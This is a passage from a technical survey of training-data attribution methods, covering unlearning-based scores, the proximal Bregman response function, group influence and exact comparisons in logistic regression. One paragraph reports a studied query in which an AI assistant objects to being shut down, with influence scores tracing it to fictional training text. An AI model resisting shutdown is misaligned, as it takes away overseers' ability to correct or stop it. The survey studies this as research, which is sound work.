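In leave-one-out further training, the example merely sits out while the rest of the data keeps shaping the model. Unlearning pushes the model away from the example directly. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, use this for a method called UnTrac. An ordinary training step subtracts the gradient of the loss, while UnTrac adds it:

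θ ← θ + η∇L(zₖ, θ)

Here η is the step size. This step is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on zₖ. The score is the query's loss after unlearning minus its loss before. A positive score means the example is helpful, because the query's loss rises when the model fits the example worse.

The example of four numbers with the penalty ½t² shows that plain ascent has no stopping point. The fit starts at 2, where the gradient for the number 3 is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the first ascent step moves the fit to 1.9. The gradient there is −1.1, so the next step moves the fit to 1.79. Each step increases the distance from 3 by 10%, so the fit reaches 0.41 after ten steps and −3.73 after twenty.

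Actual removal does have one. Removing the 3 without renormalising the other weights gives a fit of 1.857, which ascent passes between its first and second steps. Leave-one-out further training with the weights unchanged first moves the fit in the same direction as ascent, from 2 to 1.975, but then settles at 1.857, where the other numbers and the penalty hold it. Removal with renormalising raises the fit to 2.167, while ascent never raises it.

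The number of steps can also change the score's sign. Suppose the query is the number 1. Ascent on the 3 first moves the fit closer to 1, so the query's loss falls and the 3 appears harmful. The fit then moves past 1, and from the twelfth step on, the loss is higher than at the start, so the 3 appears helpful. The definition of an unlearning score therefore includes the step size, the number of steps and the optimizer.

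Isonuma and Titov tested UnTrac on whole datasets. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight text collections, then retrained it without each collection in turn. Every retraining run had the same number of steps, so the remaining collections filled the gap, much as in removal with renormalising. For three sets of undesirable text, they compared the resulting changes in loss with each method's scores. With collections of equal size, the correlations were:

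| Method | Toxic language | Gender-biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

With collections of unequal size, UnTrac's correlations were 0.40, 0.52 and 0.25, while those of the gradient dot product were −0.25, 0.45 and −0.52. The evidence favours unlearning over a single gradient comparison, but eight training collections is a very small sample. Isonuma and Titov averaged correlations over subsets of each test set to make them more reliable, but this did not increase the number of training collections. They also chose their settings using the toxic-language test.

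Those settings greatly affected the results. On toxic language, UnTrac had a correlation of 0.42 with Adam but −0.15 with plain gradient ascent. A single step also did worse than a full pass through the data. The successful version of UnTrac therefore differed considerably from the single small step of plain gradient ascent that corresponds to the gradient dot product.

Unlearning can also damage abilities that the query happens to need. Isonuma and Titov tested for this with a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on four small tasks. Two tasks resembled the test task, and two did not. One task of each kind required answers in the test's format, such as digits instead of words. UnTrac correctly ranked both related tasks above both unrelated ones, but it overestimated the unrelated task with the matching format, giving it a standardised score of −0.57 when retraining gave −1.06. The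 same happened with a second set of tasks. Pushing a model to give wrong answers in digits probably makes it somewhat worse at every task with answers in digits.

### Unlearning the query instead

UnTrac has to unlearn each training example or dataset separately. The reverse method unlearns the query instead, which takes only one round of unlearning per query, and then measures how much the loss on each training example rises. The examples whose loss rises most are the candidate influences on the query.

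Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, apply this to models that generate pictures from captions. The query is a generated picture, which was never in the training set, but they unlearn it as though it had been. To stop the model from losing everything else, they minimise

−L(q, θ) + (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀF(θ − θ̂)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which is used in place of the Hessian. The second term approximates the rise in total training loss as the parameters move away from θ̂.

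This term gives unlearning a stopping point, which plain ascent lacks. In the penalised example, applying the same objective to the number 3, with the exact curvature of 2 in place of F, gives −½(t − 3)² + 4(t − 2)². Its minimum is at 13/7, or 1.857. This is exactly the fit after removing the 3 without renormalising, because the losses are quadratic. For a neural network, both the quadratic form and the approximate F introduce error.

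To test the method, Wang and colleagues removed the training images it ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much the loss on the generated picture had risen. They did this for 110 pictures from a model trained on about 118,000 photographs. The rises below are in thousandths:

| Method for choosing images to remove | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 |
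| Image similarity (DINO features) | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Best gradient-based method (D-TRAK) | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning the query | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Unlearning the query by plain ascent | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Random removal raised the loss by the same amount at both sizes, so retraining itself probably accounts for most of that rise. Random removal is therefore the useful baseline. Unlearning the query clearly beats both random removal and image similarity, but its lead over D-TRAK is within the standard errors.

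Plain gradient ascent was no better than chance. The version that worked for these models took a single step, θ̂ + (α/n)F⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂), where α sets the step size. The penalty's gradient is zero at θ̂, so in a single step its only effect is to rescale the loss gradient by F⁻¹. This fits the results of Isonuma and Titov, whose method also failed with plain gradients but worked with an optimizer that rescales them.

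Attribution still takes a lot of computation after the reversal, because every training image needs a new loss measurement for every query. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that an improved version takes about two hours per query for 100,000 images. They trained a fast image search to approximate its rankings.

### Why the two directions agree, and when they stop

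A small ascent step on the training example changes the parameters by η∇L(zₖ, θ̂). To first order, the query's loss then changes by

η ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

A small step on the query changes the parameters by η∇L(q, θ̂), and the training example's loss changes by

η ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)ᵀ∇L(q, θ̂)

These are the same number because the order of the vectors in a dot product does not matter. They remain equal with an inverse Hessian between the two gradients, because the Hessian is symmetric.

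This symmetry does not hold for the next terms in the approximation. For a step on the training example, the second-order term is ½η²∇L(zₖ, θ̂)ᵀ∇²L(q, θ̂)∇L(zₖ, θ̂), which grows with the square of the example's gradient. For a step on the query, q and zₖ swap roles. The two steps therefore have different effects when one of the examples is an outlier with a very large gradient.

In the penalised example, let the query be 1 and the training example be 10. At the fitted value of 2, their gradients are +1 and −8. With a step size of 0.1, the first-order score is therefore −0.8 either way.

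| Ascent steps | Unlearn the 10, change in loss on the 1 | Unlearn the 1, change in loss on the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| Three | +0.86 | −2.59 |

After three steps, the 10 scores as helpful in one direction and harmful in the other. Unlearning the 10 moves the fit past the query, while unlearning the 1 moves it only slightly.

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, tested the symmetry with training instead of unlearning. They measured how much the test loss changed when they removed training data, and how much the loss on the original training data changed when they added the test data to training. In logistic regression, with one training and one test example at a time, the correlations between the two changes ranged from 0.967 to 0.998 on three image datasets. The rank correlations were lower, from 0.73 to 0.90, because many examples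 had almost the same score.

For neural networks, the effects of single examples were too noisy to compare, so Ko and colleagues used 30 groups of training images with between 0% and 100% wrong labels. The correlations between the two directions were between 0.855 and 0.975. This is good evidence that the two directions can agree even for changes too large for the derivation to cover, a limit Ko and colleagues note. But groups that differ so much in quality are also easy to rank. Ko and colleagues define the score as the loss with the added or removed data minus the loss without it, so a helpful example has a negative score in both directions.

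Isonuma and Titov found that the symmetry has limits in language models. In the test with equal collections, their reversed method, UnTrac-Inv, had correlations of 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58 with retraining. This was about as good as UnTrac overall, but it required a large batch and few steps. On toxic language, UnTrac-Inv's accuracy rose for the first several passes and then declined, and with a batch of one it stayed poor throughout.

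### Imitating the removal of a whole group

An artist asking whether a model depends on a certain style needs a score for a group of images. Adding up scores for single images can give the wrong answer, because similar images can substitute for one another. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning to approximate a model retrained without the whole group.

GUDA unlearns a class of pictures from a model that generates images by removing noise in many steps. In ordinary training, the model sees a noisy version of a picture and learns to predict the noise. GUDA instead adds noise to a picture from the unwanted class and trains the model to steer towards similar pictures outside that class. It gives more weight to pictures that were more likely to have produced the noisy version. In its exact form, this objective is equivalent to ordinary training on the remaining data, so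 its target is the same model as retraining. The practical version uses only the ten nearest pictures. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the remaining data close to the original ones.

GUDA measures behaviour with the ELBO, a computable lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives an image. It subtracts the unlearned model's ELBO from the original's. A positive score means the group is helpful, because the original model fits the image better.

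Murata and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models, each without one of the ten classes, to find which class most influenced each of 2,048 generated images. GUDA gave the same result as this retraining for 72.7% of the images, compared with 71.6% for DAS, a gradient-based method, 66.2% for similarity of image features, and 10% expected by chance. GUDA took about two hours, DAS took 35, and retraining took 208.

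GUDA agrees with retraining mostly on the top class. Across all ten classes, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.265, and DAS did no better. When Murata and colleagues estimated the reference log-probabilities more directly, GUDA's agreement on the top class dropped to 64.5%, still slightly ahead of DAS. GUDA is therefore reasonable for identifying the main class behind an image but weak at dividing credit among the rest.

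The length of unlearning mattered less than it does for plain ascent. Agreement on the top class was 61.0% after 10 passes, 72.7% after 20 and 71.7% after 50. A different unlearning objective reached only 61.9%. With an objective designed to match the retrained model, unlearning can level off near that model, but checking how near still requires some retraining.

Artistic styles were harder. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles and scored 16 of them. GUDA picked the same top style as retraining for 45.6% of 320 images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. The rank correlation was 0.239. They also adapted the earlier method of unlearning the generated picture, which had succeeded at finding influential single images, by adding up its scores over 20 images per style. It matched retraining for only 4.7% of images, below the 6% expected by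 chance. The retrained models also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the comparison tests removing a style only from the fine-tuning data, not from all the data used to train the generator.

### The perturbations side by side

The table gives behaviour as the query's loss wherever possible. In each row, θ′ is the model after that row's change and training process.

| Perturbation | What changes | Training process | Score | Sign for a helpful example | Question it answers |
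|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | zₖ leaves the training set | Retraining from scratch | L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ̂) | Positive | How would the model behave if it had never seen this example? |
| Upweighting | zₖ gains a little weight | Re-optimization near the finished model | −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(zₖ, θ̂) | Negative | What would happen if this example counted slightly more? |
| Mixture | zₖ gains a share of the total weight and all other examples lose some | Re-optimization near the finished model | −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹[∇L(zₖ, θ̂) − ḡ] | Negative, relative to the average example | What would happen if this example displaced a little of all the data? |
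| Further training | zₖ sits out the extra training | A limited run, averaged over random orders | E[L(q, θ̂ + Δ₋ₖ) − L(q, θ̂ + Δ)] | Positive | How sensitive is the finished model to this example now? |
| Further training for one step | zₖ sits out one step | One gradient step of size η | (η/n)∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ∇L(zₖ, θ̂) | Positive | How much would this example help the query in the next small step? |
| Unlearning the example | The model fits zₖ worse | Gradient ascent on zₖ | L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ̂) | Positive | Does the query suffer when the model unlearns this example? |
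| Unlearning the query | The model fits q worse | Ascent on q, with rescaled gradients or a penalty | L(zₖ, θ′) − L(zₖ, θ̂) | Positive | Which training examples does the model fit worse after unlearning the query? |
| Training on the query | q joins the training data | Retraining or brief further training | L(zₖ, θ′) − L(zₖ, θ̂) | Negative | Which training examples does the model fit better after learning the query? |
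| Unlearning a group | The model loses a class or style | Training towards the remaining data | ELBO(q, θ̂) − ELBO(q, θ′) | Positive | Roughly how would the model behave if it had never seen this group? |

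## What influence functions estimate in neural networks

The influence function formula has a clear meaning for a fully trained model whose loss has a single lowest point. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions, and their influence scores often disagree with the results of leave-one-out retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) attribute most of the disagreement to a difference in what the two methods measure. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) attribute it to noise, because retraining on identical data can produce a different model.

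### Three assumptions that fail

The classical derivation assumes that the loss has one optimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian there has an inverse.

The standard derivation of influence functions assumes a unique optimum. But a network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and the starting values help determine which fit it ends with. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at zero. One training example has the loss ½(u − 3)² and the other has the loss ½(v − 5)², so training ends at u = 3 and v = 5. If we remove the second example, the remaining loss doesn't depend on v, so v stays at 0 if we retrain from scratch and at 5 if we retrain from the finished model. Both results fit the remaining example perfectly.

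If the query's loss is also ½(v − 5)², removing the second example raises that loss by 12.5 when the model is retrained from its original starting values (a cold start), but doesn't change it when retraining starts from the finished model (a warm start). The influence function also gives a score of zero, because the finished model fits the second example perfectly and the gradient of that example's loss is therefore zero.

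**Convergence.** Developers often stop training before the minimum, so the finished model would keep changing even with no example missing.

The upweighting formula requires an invertible Hessian, but the Hessian has no inverse if its curvature is zero in some direction. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative. Suppose a model outputs w², the target is 4, and training has stopped at w = 1. The loss ½(w² − 4)² has a gradient of −6 and a second derivative of −2 there. The formula gives −(−6)/(−2) = −3, so it predicts that extra weight on the example would push w away from 2, where the model fits the example.

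The Gauss-Newton matrix, G, avoids negative curvature. The Hessian combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's output with the curvature of the output as a function of the parameters. G keeps only the first part:

G = average of JᵀH_yJ over the training examples

J contains the rate of change of each output with respect to each parameter, and H_y is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the example, J is 2 and H_y is 1, so G is 4 and the response is +1.5, towards the better fit. G is not negative in any direction if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual classification loss are.

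G can still be zero in some directions, so researchers add the damping term λI. The estimated change in the parameters from removing zₖ becomes

(1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

Damping also changes what the formula estimates, because it acts like adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the objective, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. In a direction with curvature c, damping multiplies the undamped response by c/(c + λ). When λ is 0.001, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 99.9% of its response, while a direction with curvature 0.001 keeps half. Bae and colleagues compare this effect to training the finished model for a limited number of further steps.

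### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues looked for a training objective that the damped formula does approximate, even for a network that has many optima and has not converged. With f(θ, xᵢ) as the model's output on the input xᵢ, their objective is to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ̂, xᵢ)) + ε L(zₖ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Setting ε to −1/n represents removal. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, gives the minimising parameters for each value of ε.

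The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to those of the finished model. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss rises above its own tangent. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the output y, and ŷ is the finished model's output, then

D(y, ŷ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ) − ∇ℓ(ŷ)ᵀ(y − ŷ)

Subtracting the tangent removes the slope that further training would follow to improve the fit. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the true labels.

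The second term changes the weight of the chosen example. The third term, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters close to θ̂. When ε is zero, θ̂ minimises the whole objective, even if training stopped early.

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 show the effect of the first term. Suppose again that training, without a penalty, has stopped at t = 2.5 on its way to 4. The Bregman term for each number is ½(t − 2.5)², which is smallest at 2.5, so it doesn't move t towards 4. With no damping, removing the 3 means minimising ½(t − 2.5)² − ⅛(t − 3)², which lowers t by 0.167, to 2.333.

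The influence function estimates a fall of 0.125, which has the wrong sign for retraining to convergence but the right sign and about the right size for the PBRF. Damping shrinks both the estimate and the PBRF's change. With λ = 1, the PBRF falls by 0.071 and the formula predicts a fall of 0.0625.

To derive the damped formula, consider a small move Δ away from θ̂. The slope of the first term becomes GΔ, the penalty contributes λΔ, and the example contributes ε∇L(zₖ, θ̂). These must sum to zero at the new minimum, so

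Δ ≈ −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

Setting ε to −1/n gives the damped removal formula. In the classical derivation G approximates the Hessian, but here it is the exact curvature of the first term at θ̂. The remaining errors come from extrapolating a small change in weight to full removal, and from approximating the inverse of a very large matrix.

Influence function estimates agree with the PBRF partly by construction, because the PBRF's definition includes each way the formula departs from retraining. One can construct a matching counterfactual for almost any score. Experiments are needed to measure the remaining errors and to test whether the PBRF is useful to know.

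### Five parts of the gap

To measure the gap, Bae and colleagues trained each network on all its data for a set number of passes, then chose 20 training examples at random. For each one, they computed six versions of the model without it:

1. A cold start, trained from the original starting values for one and a half times as long as the original. The first part of the run used the original order of batches.
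2. A warm start, trained from the finished model for half as long as the original.
3. A warm start with the damping penalty.
4. The PBRF, which also replaces the training loss with the Bregman term.
5. The linearised PBRF.
6. The influence function estimate, computed with an iterative solver called LiSSA.

The table gives the average distance between the outputs of each version and the next, measured on the training data. The warm-start column compares the first two versions, the proximity column compares the second and third, and so on.

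| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer and diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
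| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The outputs have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The distances also don't add up to the total gap, because one change can partly undo another.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because they separate the solutions to different problems, and the last two "errors" because they are failures to solve the PBRF problem accurately. The gaps are much larger than the errors in most rows. Influence functions match the PBRF least closely for the Transformer, a two-layer language model, where the linearisation error is about 8% of the largest gap.

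They also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. These are the correlations with the influence function estimates:

| Model and data | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, concrete strength | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Small network, energy efficiency | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| LeNet, MNIST | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
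| VGG13, MNIST | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so the individual correlations for retraining mean little. The contrast with the PBRF is still clear. Rankings agree less well in some cases, such as LeNet, where the rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.52.

To isolate the effect of stopping early, Bae and colleagues also compared two copies of the finished model, one trained further with the example and one without it, as Wei and colleagues later did. Compared with an ordinary warm start, this raised the correlation with influence functions from 0.24 to 0.52 on the concrete data, from 0.44 to 0.92 on the energy data, from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. The correlation with the PBRF was still higher, between 0.85 and 0.98. These runs used the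 Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so the high agreement does not depend on G.

In a small MNIST network, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced all the gaps and errors. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. A heavily damped score can therefore be a very accurate estimate of a quantity that is further from the result of retraining.

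For some purposes the difference may not matter. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a training set of handwritten digits, then ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions performed similarly. But the only baseline was checking examples at random, so the test doesn't show whether checking the examples with the highest loss would work as well.

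### Groups of examples

Linearisation error was tiny for single examples in most of these networks, but it rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) studies this error directly, using the PBRF instead of retraining as the reference that group scores have to match.

The standard score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. A sum near zero can mean either that every member has little effect or that large effects cancel. The sum also ignores the fact that removing a group removes its curvature. The same omission made the estimate for removing the number 10 from the four numbers −1.5 instead of −2.

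Choi and colleagues measured the spread within a group as half the variance of its members' scores. Among groups that each contained 1% of the training data, those with a larger spread tended to have a larger squared error in the group score. This held for logistic regression on pictures of dogs and fish, a small network on MNIST, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

They then split each group into two clusters with similar gradients and gave each cluster's contribution its own multiplier, chosen by adding the group's own curvature to the linearised objective. In the four-number example, a single multiplier of 4/3 is enough to turn −1.5 into −2.

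To test the correction, they removed 100 random groups per model and predicted the change in loss on each of 100 test examples. R² measures how closely the predictions match the reference values, where 1 is a perfect match. On the dog and fish pictures, the median R² was 0.891 with one multiplier for the whole group and 0.945 with two. With the second multiplier, the median rose from 0.965 to 0.975 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.993 to 0.995 on MNIST. The uncorrected sum did worse than one multiplier on all three datasets.

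These are good results for predicting the PBRF. They carry over to actual removal most easily for logistic regression, because the PBRF and retraining give nearly the same result if training has converged and damping is light. For the two neural networks, a high R² doesn't show that the first three gaps are small.

### The same target for language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use the PBRF as their target for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining such a model without one passage would take far too much compute, and they also accept the argument that the formula does not estimate the effect of retraining.

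Their method, EK-FAC, approximates G separately for each layer in a form that takes little computation to invert. They checked it by computing scores for 500 training examples and correlating them with the PBRF. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster for multiple queries. Both were more accurate than the gradient dot product. For the language model, the PBRF values were themselves approximate, because the researchers could not be sure they had fully minimised the PBRF objective. The largest model they analysed was about 64 times the size of the largest one on which they checked EK-FAC, and it needed an extra approximation to fit in memory.

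In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is about to lose its human companions, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

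Grosse and colleagues use scores like these to compare explanations of a behaviour. If the assistant's objection came from planning, they would expect passages about complex plans among the top results, but they found none. They conclude that the scores strongly support a simpler explanation, that the model was imitating its training text. The scores are only weak evidence against planning, in their view, because the influence behind it might be spread over so many passages that none would stand out.

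The scores also led to the prediction that training on text in one order does little to teach a model the reverse order. A passage that mentions the first US president before naming George Washington had a clear influence on a query in the same order, but a passage in the reverse order had almost none. Similarly, a set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query, while the same sentences in the opposite order scored 0.030. Grosse and colleagues warned that real training might still generalise across word order in ways that influence functions miss. In later training experiments, language models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A, which supported the prediction for simple facts.

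It is reasonable to use local scores to suggest where a behaviour came from, because that hypothesis can be tested in other ways. The scores are weaker evidence that the behaviour would disappear without certain passages. Grosse and colleagues expect the scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new circuits, and do not test how well the PBRF reflects the training process. They also scored only pretrained models, so the results concern how a model became able to produce a response, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

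### Training as a draw from a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues still estimate the effect of removal, but they treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. They define the distributional influence of zₖ as the difference between the distribution of the behaviour measure for models trained on all the data and its distribution for models trained without zₖ.

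That difference can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of measure affects which data look important. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the mean prediction the most, while removing another barely shifted the mean but made the predictions vary much more between runs. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the concrete data by their measured effects, the top tenth by mean and the top tenth by variance overlapped by 8%, about what would be expected by chance.

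Their first derivation of influence functions starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. Let r be the response of the parameters per unit of weight taken away from zₖ. If each step uses all the data, then r changes by

r ← r − η[Hr − ∇L(zₖ, θ)]

With the parameters at a minimum, r stops changing when Hr = ∇L(zₖ, θ̂). If the Hessian H is invertible, then r = H⁻¹∇L(zₖ, θ̂), the classical response to removing weight. For the number 10 in the unpenalised four-number example, r settles at −6, and multiplying by 1/4 gives the familiar estimate of −1.5.

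If the minimum has flat directions, the influence function gives only the part of r outside those directions, and the rest depends on the path training took. The proof requires that training converge to a local minimum with shrinking step sizes and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions. It does not require a convex loss. In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little.

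The second derivation treats the trained models as draws from a Boltzmann distribution, which gives higher probability to parameters with lower loss. In the limit where this distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss models, shifting each model by its influence function estimate gives approximately the distribution for the slightly reweighted data. The proof assumes that the reweighted example zₖ has the same loss at every global minimum.

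Mlodozeniec and colleagues summarise their view of the retraining evidence as "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Suppose the standard deviation of results between training runs is ten times the effect of removing one example. Comparing one run with the example to one without it then gives almost no information about the effect. Even with 200 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is as large as the effect itself.

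Their experiment removed single examples from the concrete data and retrained a small network many times. In individual runs, the predicted and actual outputs were nearly uncorrelated. The correlation between their averages approached 0.9 as the number of runs rose into the hundreds, even though the original and retrained models used independent random seeds.

This is good evidence that single removals have a measurable and predictable effect, but the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. On their poster for *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and Reid make the stronger claim that influence functions can predict the effect of leave-one-out removal when there are enough samples. The two correlations of about 0.9 do not establish that claim. Even if both held for the same network and scores, they would guarantee only that the correlation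 between influence functions and averaged retraining is at least 0.62.

The evidence for larger removals is more direct. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make a model's output vary less between runs, and the output did vary less after they retrained without those examples. Across random subsets, however, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

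### A different question or too few runs

The noise account could apply to the 2022 measurements, because Bae and colleagues retrained only once per removed example. They reused the starting values and batch order to limit randomness, but a small change early in training can still lead a network to a different minimum. They did not report how much two models trained on the same data would differ. Some of the warm-start gap may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, and the near-zero correlations with cold-start retraining would be expected under both accounts.

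Noise does not explain the other two gaps well. Further training changes a model that hasn't finished training even when no data is removed, and subtracting that change greatly improved the agreement without averaging over runs. The proximity gap depends on the chosen damping, which does not change with repeated retraining.

Averaging can also fail to remove the warm-start gap. In the two-parameter example, let v start at a random value with a mean of zero. Without the second example, v stays where it started, so the query's loss rises by at least 12.5 on average. The influence function still gives zero, which is the correct derivative because full training brings v to 5 as long as the second example has any weight. The loss jumps only when the weight reaches exactly zero, and both theorems by Mlodozeniec and colleagues concern small changes in weight.

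How often real networks behave like this probably depends on the data. In the concrete dataset, many similar examples constrain the same parameters, so removing one has a small effect that a derivative can approximate. A fact that appears in a single document is closer to the two-parameter case.

The evidence is mixed even on the concrete data. Wei and colleagues found that influence functions and other gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch. Their scores used only the finished model, while unrolled differentiation follows the whole training run, and that extra information may explain much of its success.

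A direct test would compare influence functions, the PBRF and the average of several hundred retraining runs for the same single removals in the same network. Neither paper reports such a test. If noise is the whole explanation, the correlation between influence functions and retraining should rise with more runs until it matches the correlation between influence functions and the PBRF. If influence functions and retraining measure different things, it should level off below that.

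## Exact comparisons in small models

When a neural network's attribution scores disagree with retraining, the scores may measure something other than the effect of retraining, they may be inaccurate, or the training runs may differ by chance. These causes are easier to separate in a small model with a strictly convex loss. Such a model has a single best fit, so the starting values and the order of the examples don't affect the result once training is complete. Researchers can compute each counterfactual almost exactly, and any disagreement between two exact scores then comes from a difference in what they measure.

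Li and colleagues ran this kind of test with logistic regression on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained on 20,000 pictures with a weak penalty on large parameters, which makes the loss strictly convex, and refined the fit until the length of the gradient fell below 10⁻¹². They then ranked 1,000 training pictures for each of 1,000 queries, each time changing only the behaviour measure, the perturbation or the training process.

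To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. For every pair of training examples, one checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2, or about 1% when tau is 0.98. Tau counts every pair equally, even when both examples have almost no effect on the query. Li and colleagues therefore also report how much the top 5% of the two rankings overlap and how often an example's two scores have the same sign.

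### Removing an example or adding copies of it

For upweighting, Li and colleagues added α times one example's loss to the training objective and refitted the model. If the objective averages the loss over the 20,000 examples, each example starts with a weight of 0.00005. An α of 0.00001 adds the equivalent of a fifth of a copy of the example, and an α of 0.1 adds 2,000 copies. They aligned the signs of the resulting scores with those from exact leave-one-out removal, then compared the two.

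| α | Extra copies | Kendall's tau | Overlap of top 5% | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 94% | 78% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.964 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.914 | 79% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.842 | 68% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.771 | 59% | 75% |

Removal and upweighting follow the same curve in opposite directions from the same point, so they must agree for small enough changes, apart from sign and scale. The top row is consistent with this. As the changes get larger, the rankings gradually diverge, and the top of the list changes faster than the ranking as a whole.

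Li and colleagues correctly conclude that removing and reweighting an example generally define different quantities. However, their main comparison uses 20 and 2,000 extra copies, and people who want to know how one document affected a model are rarely interested in the effect of adding 2,000 more copies. At the scale of a single example, choosing removal or upweighting hardly affects the ranking in this model.

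Another experiment compared the upweighting derivative with exact refitting after upweighting, and the agreement again fell as α grew. The paper classifies this gap as approximation error and the gap between removal and upweighting as specification mismatch, but the same curvature produces both. The derivative is an inaccurate estimate of the effect of 2,000 extra copies, and adding those copies is the wrong experiment for measuring the effect of removal.

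The signs agree less often than the rankings would suggest, and the penalty is a likely reason. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) defines removal with renormalised weights and an unchanged penalty. As in the penalised four-number example, renormalising leaves the ranking unchanged to first order but can flip the signs of scores near zero. If Li and colleagues also renormalised the weights, this would explain why the signs disagree for about a fifth of the examples even at the smallest α, and why larger values of α make so little difference.

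### Changing a label

Changing an example's label has a different derivative from changing its weight, so the two effects differ even when the changes are very small. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for squared error and the usual two-class loss, a training example's upweighting influence on a prediction equals the rate at which that prediction changes with the example's label, times the example's residual. The residual is the example's label minus the model's prediction for it.

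With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 and no penalty, changing the 10 to 11 raises the mean by 0.25. The residual of the 10 is 6, and 0.25 × 6 gives 1.5, the size of the influence estimate. If a training number equalled the mean, its residual would be zero, so giving it more weight would not change the mean, but changing its value still would.

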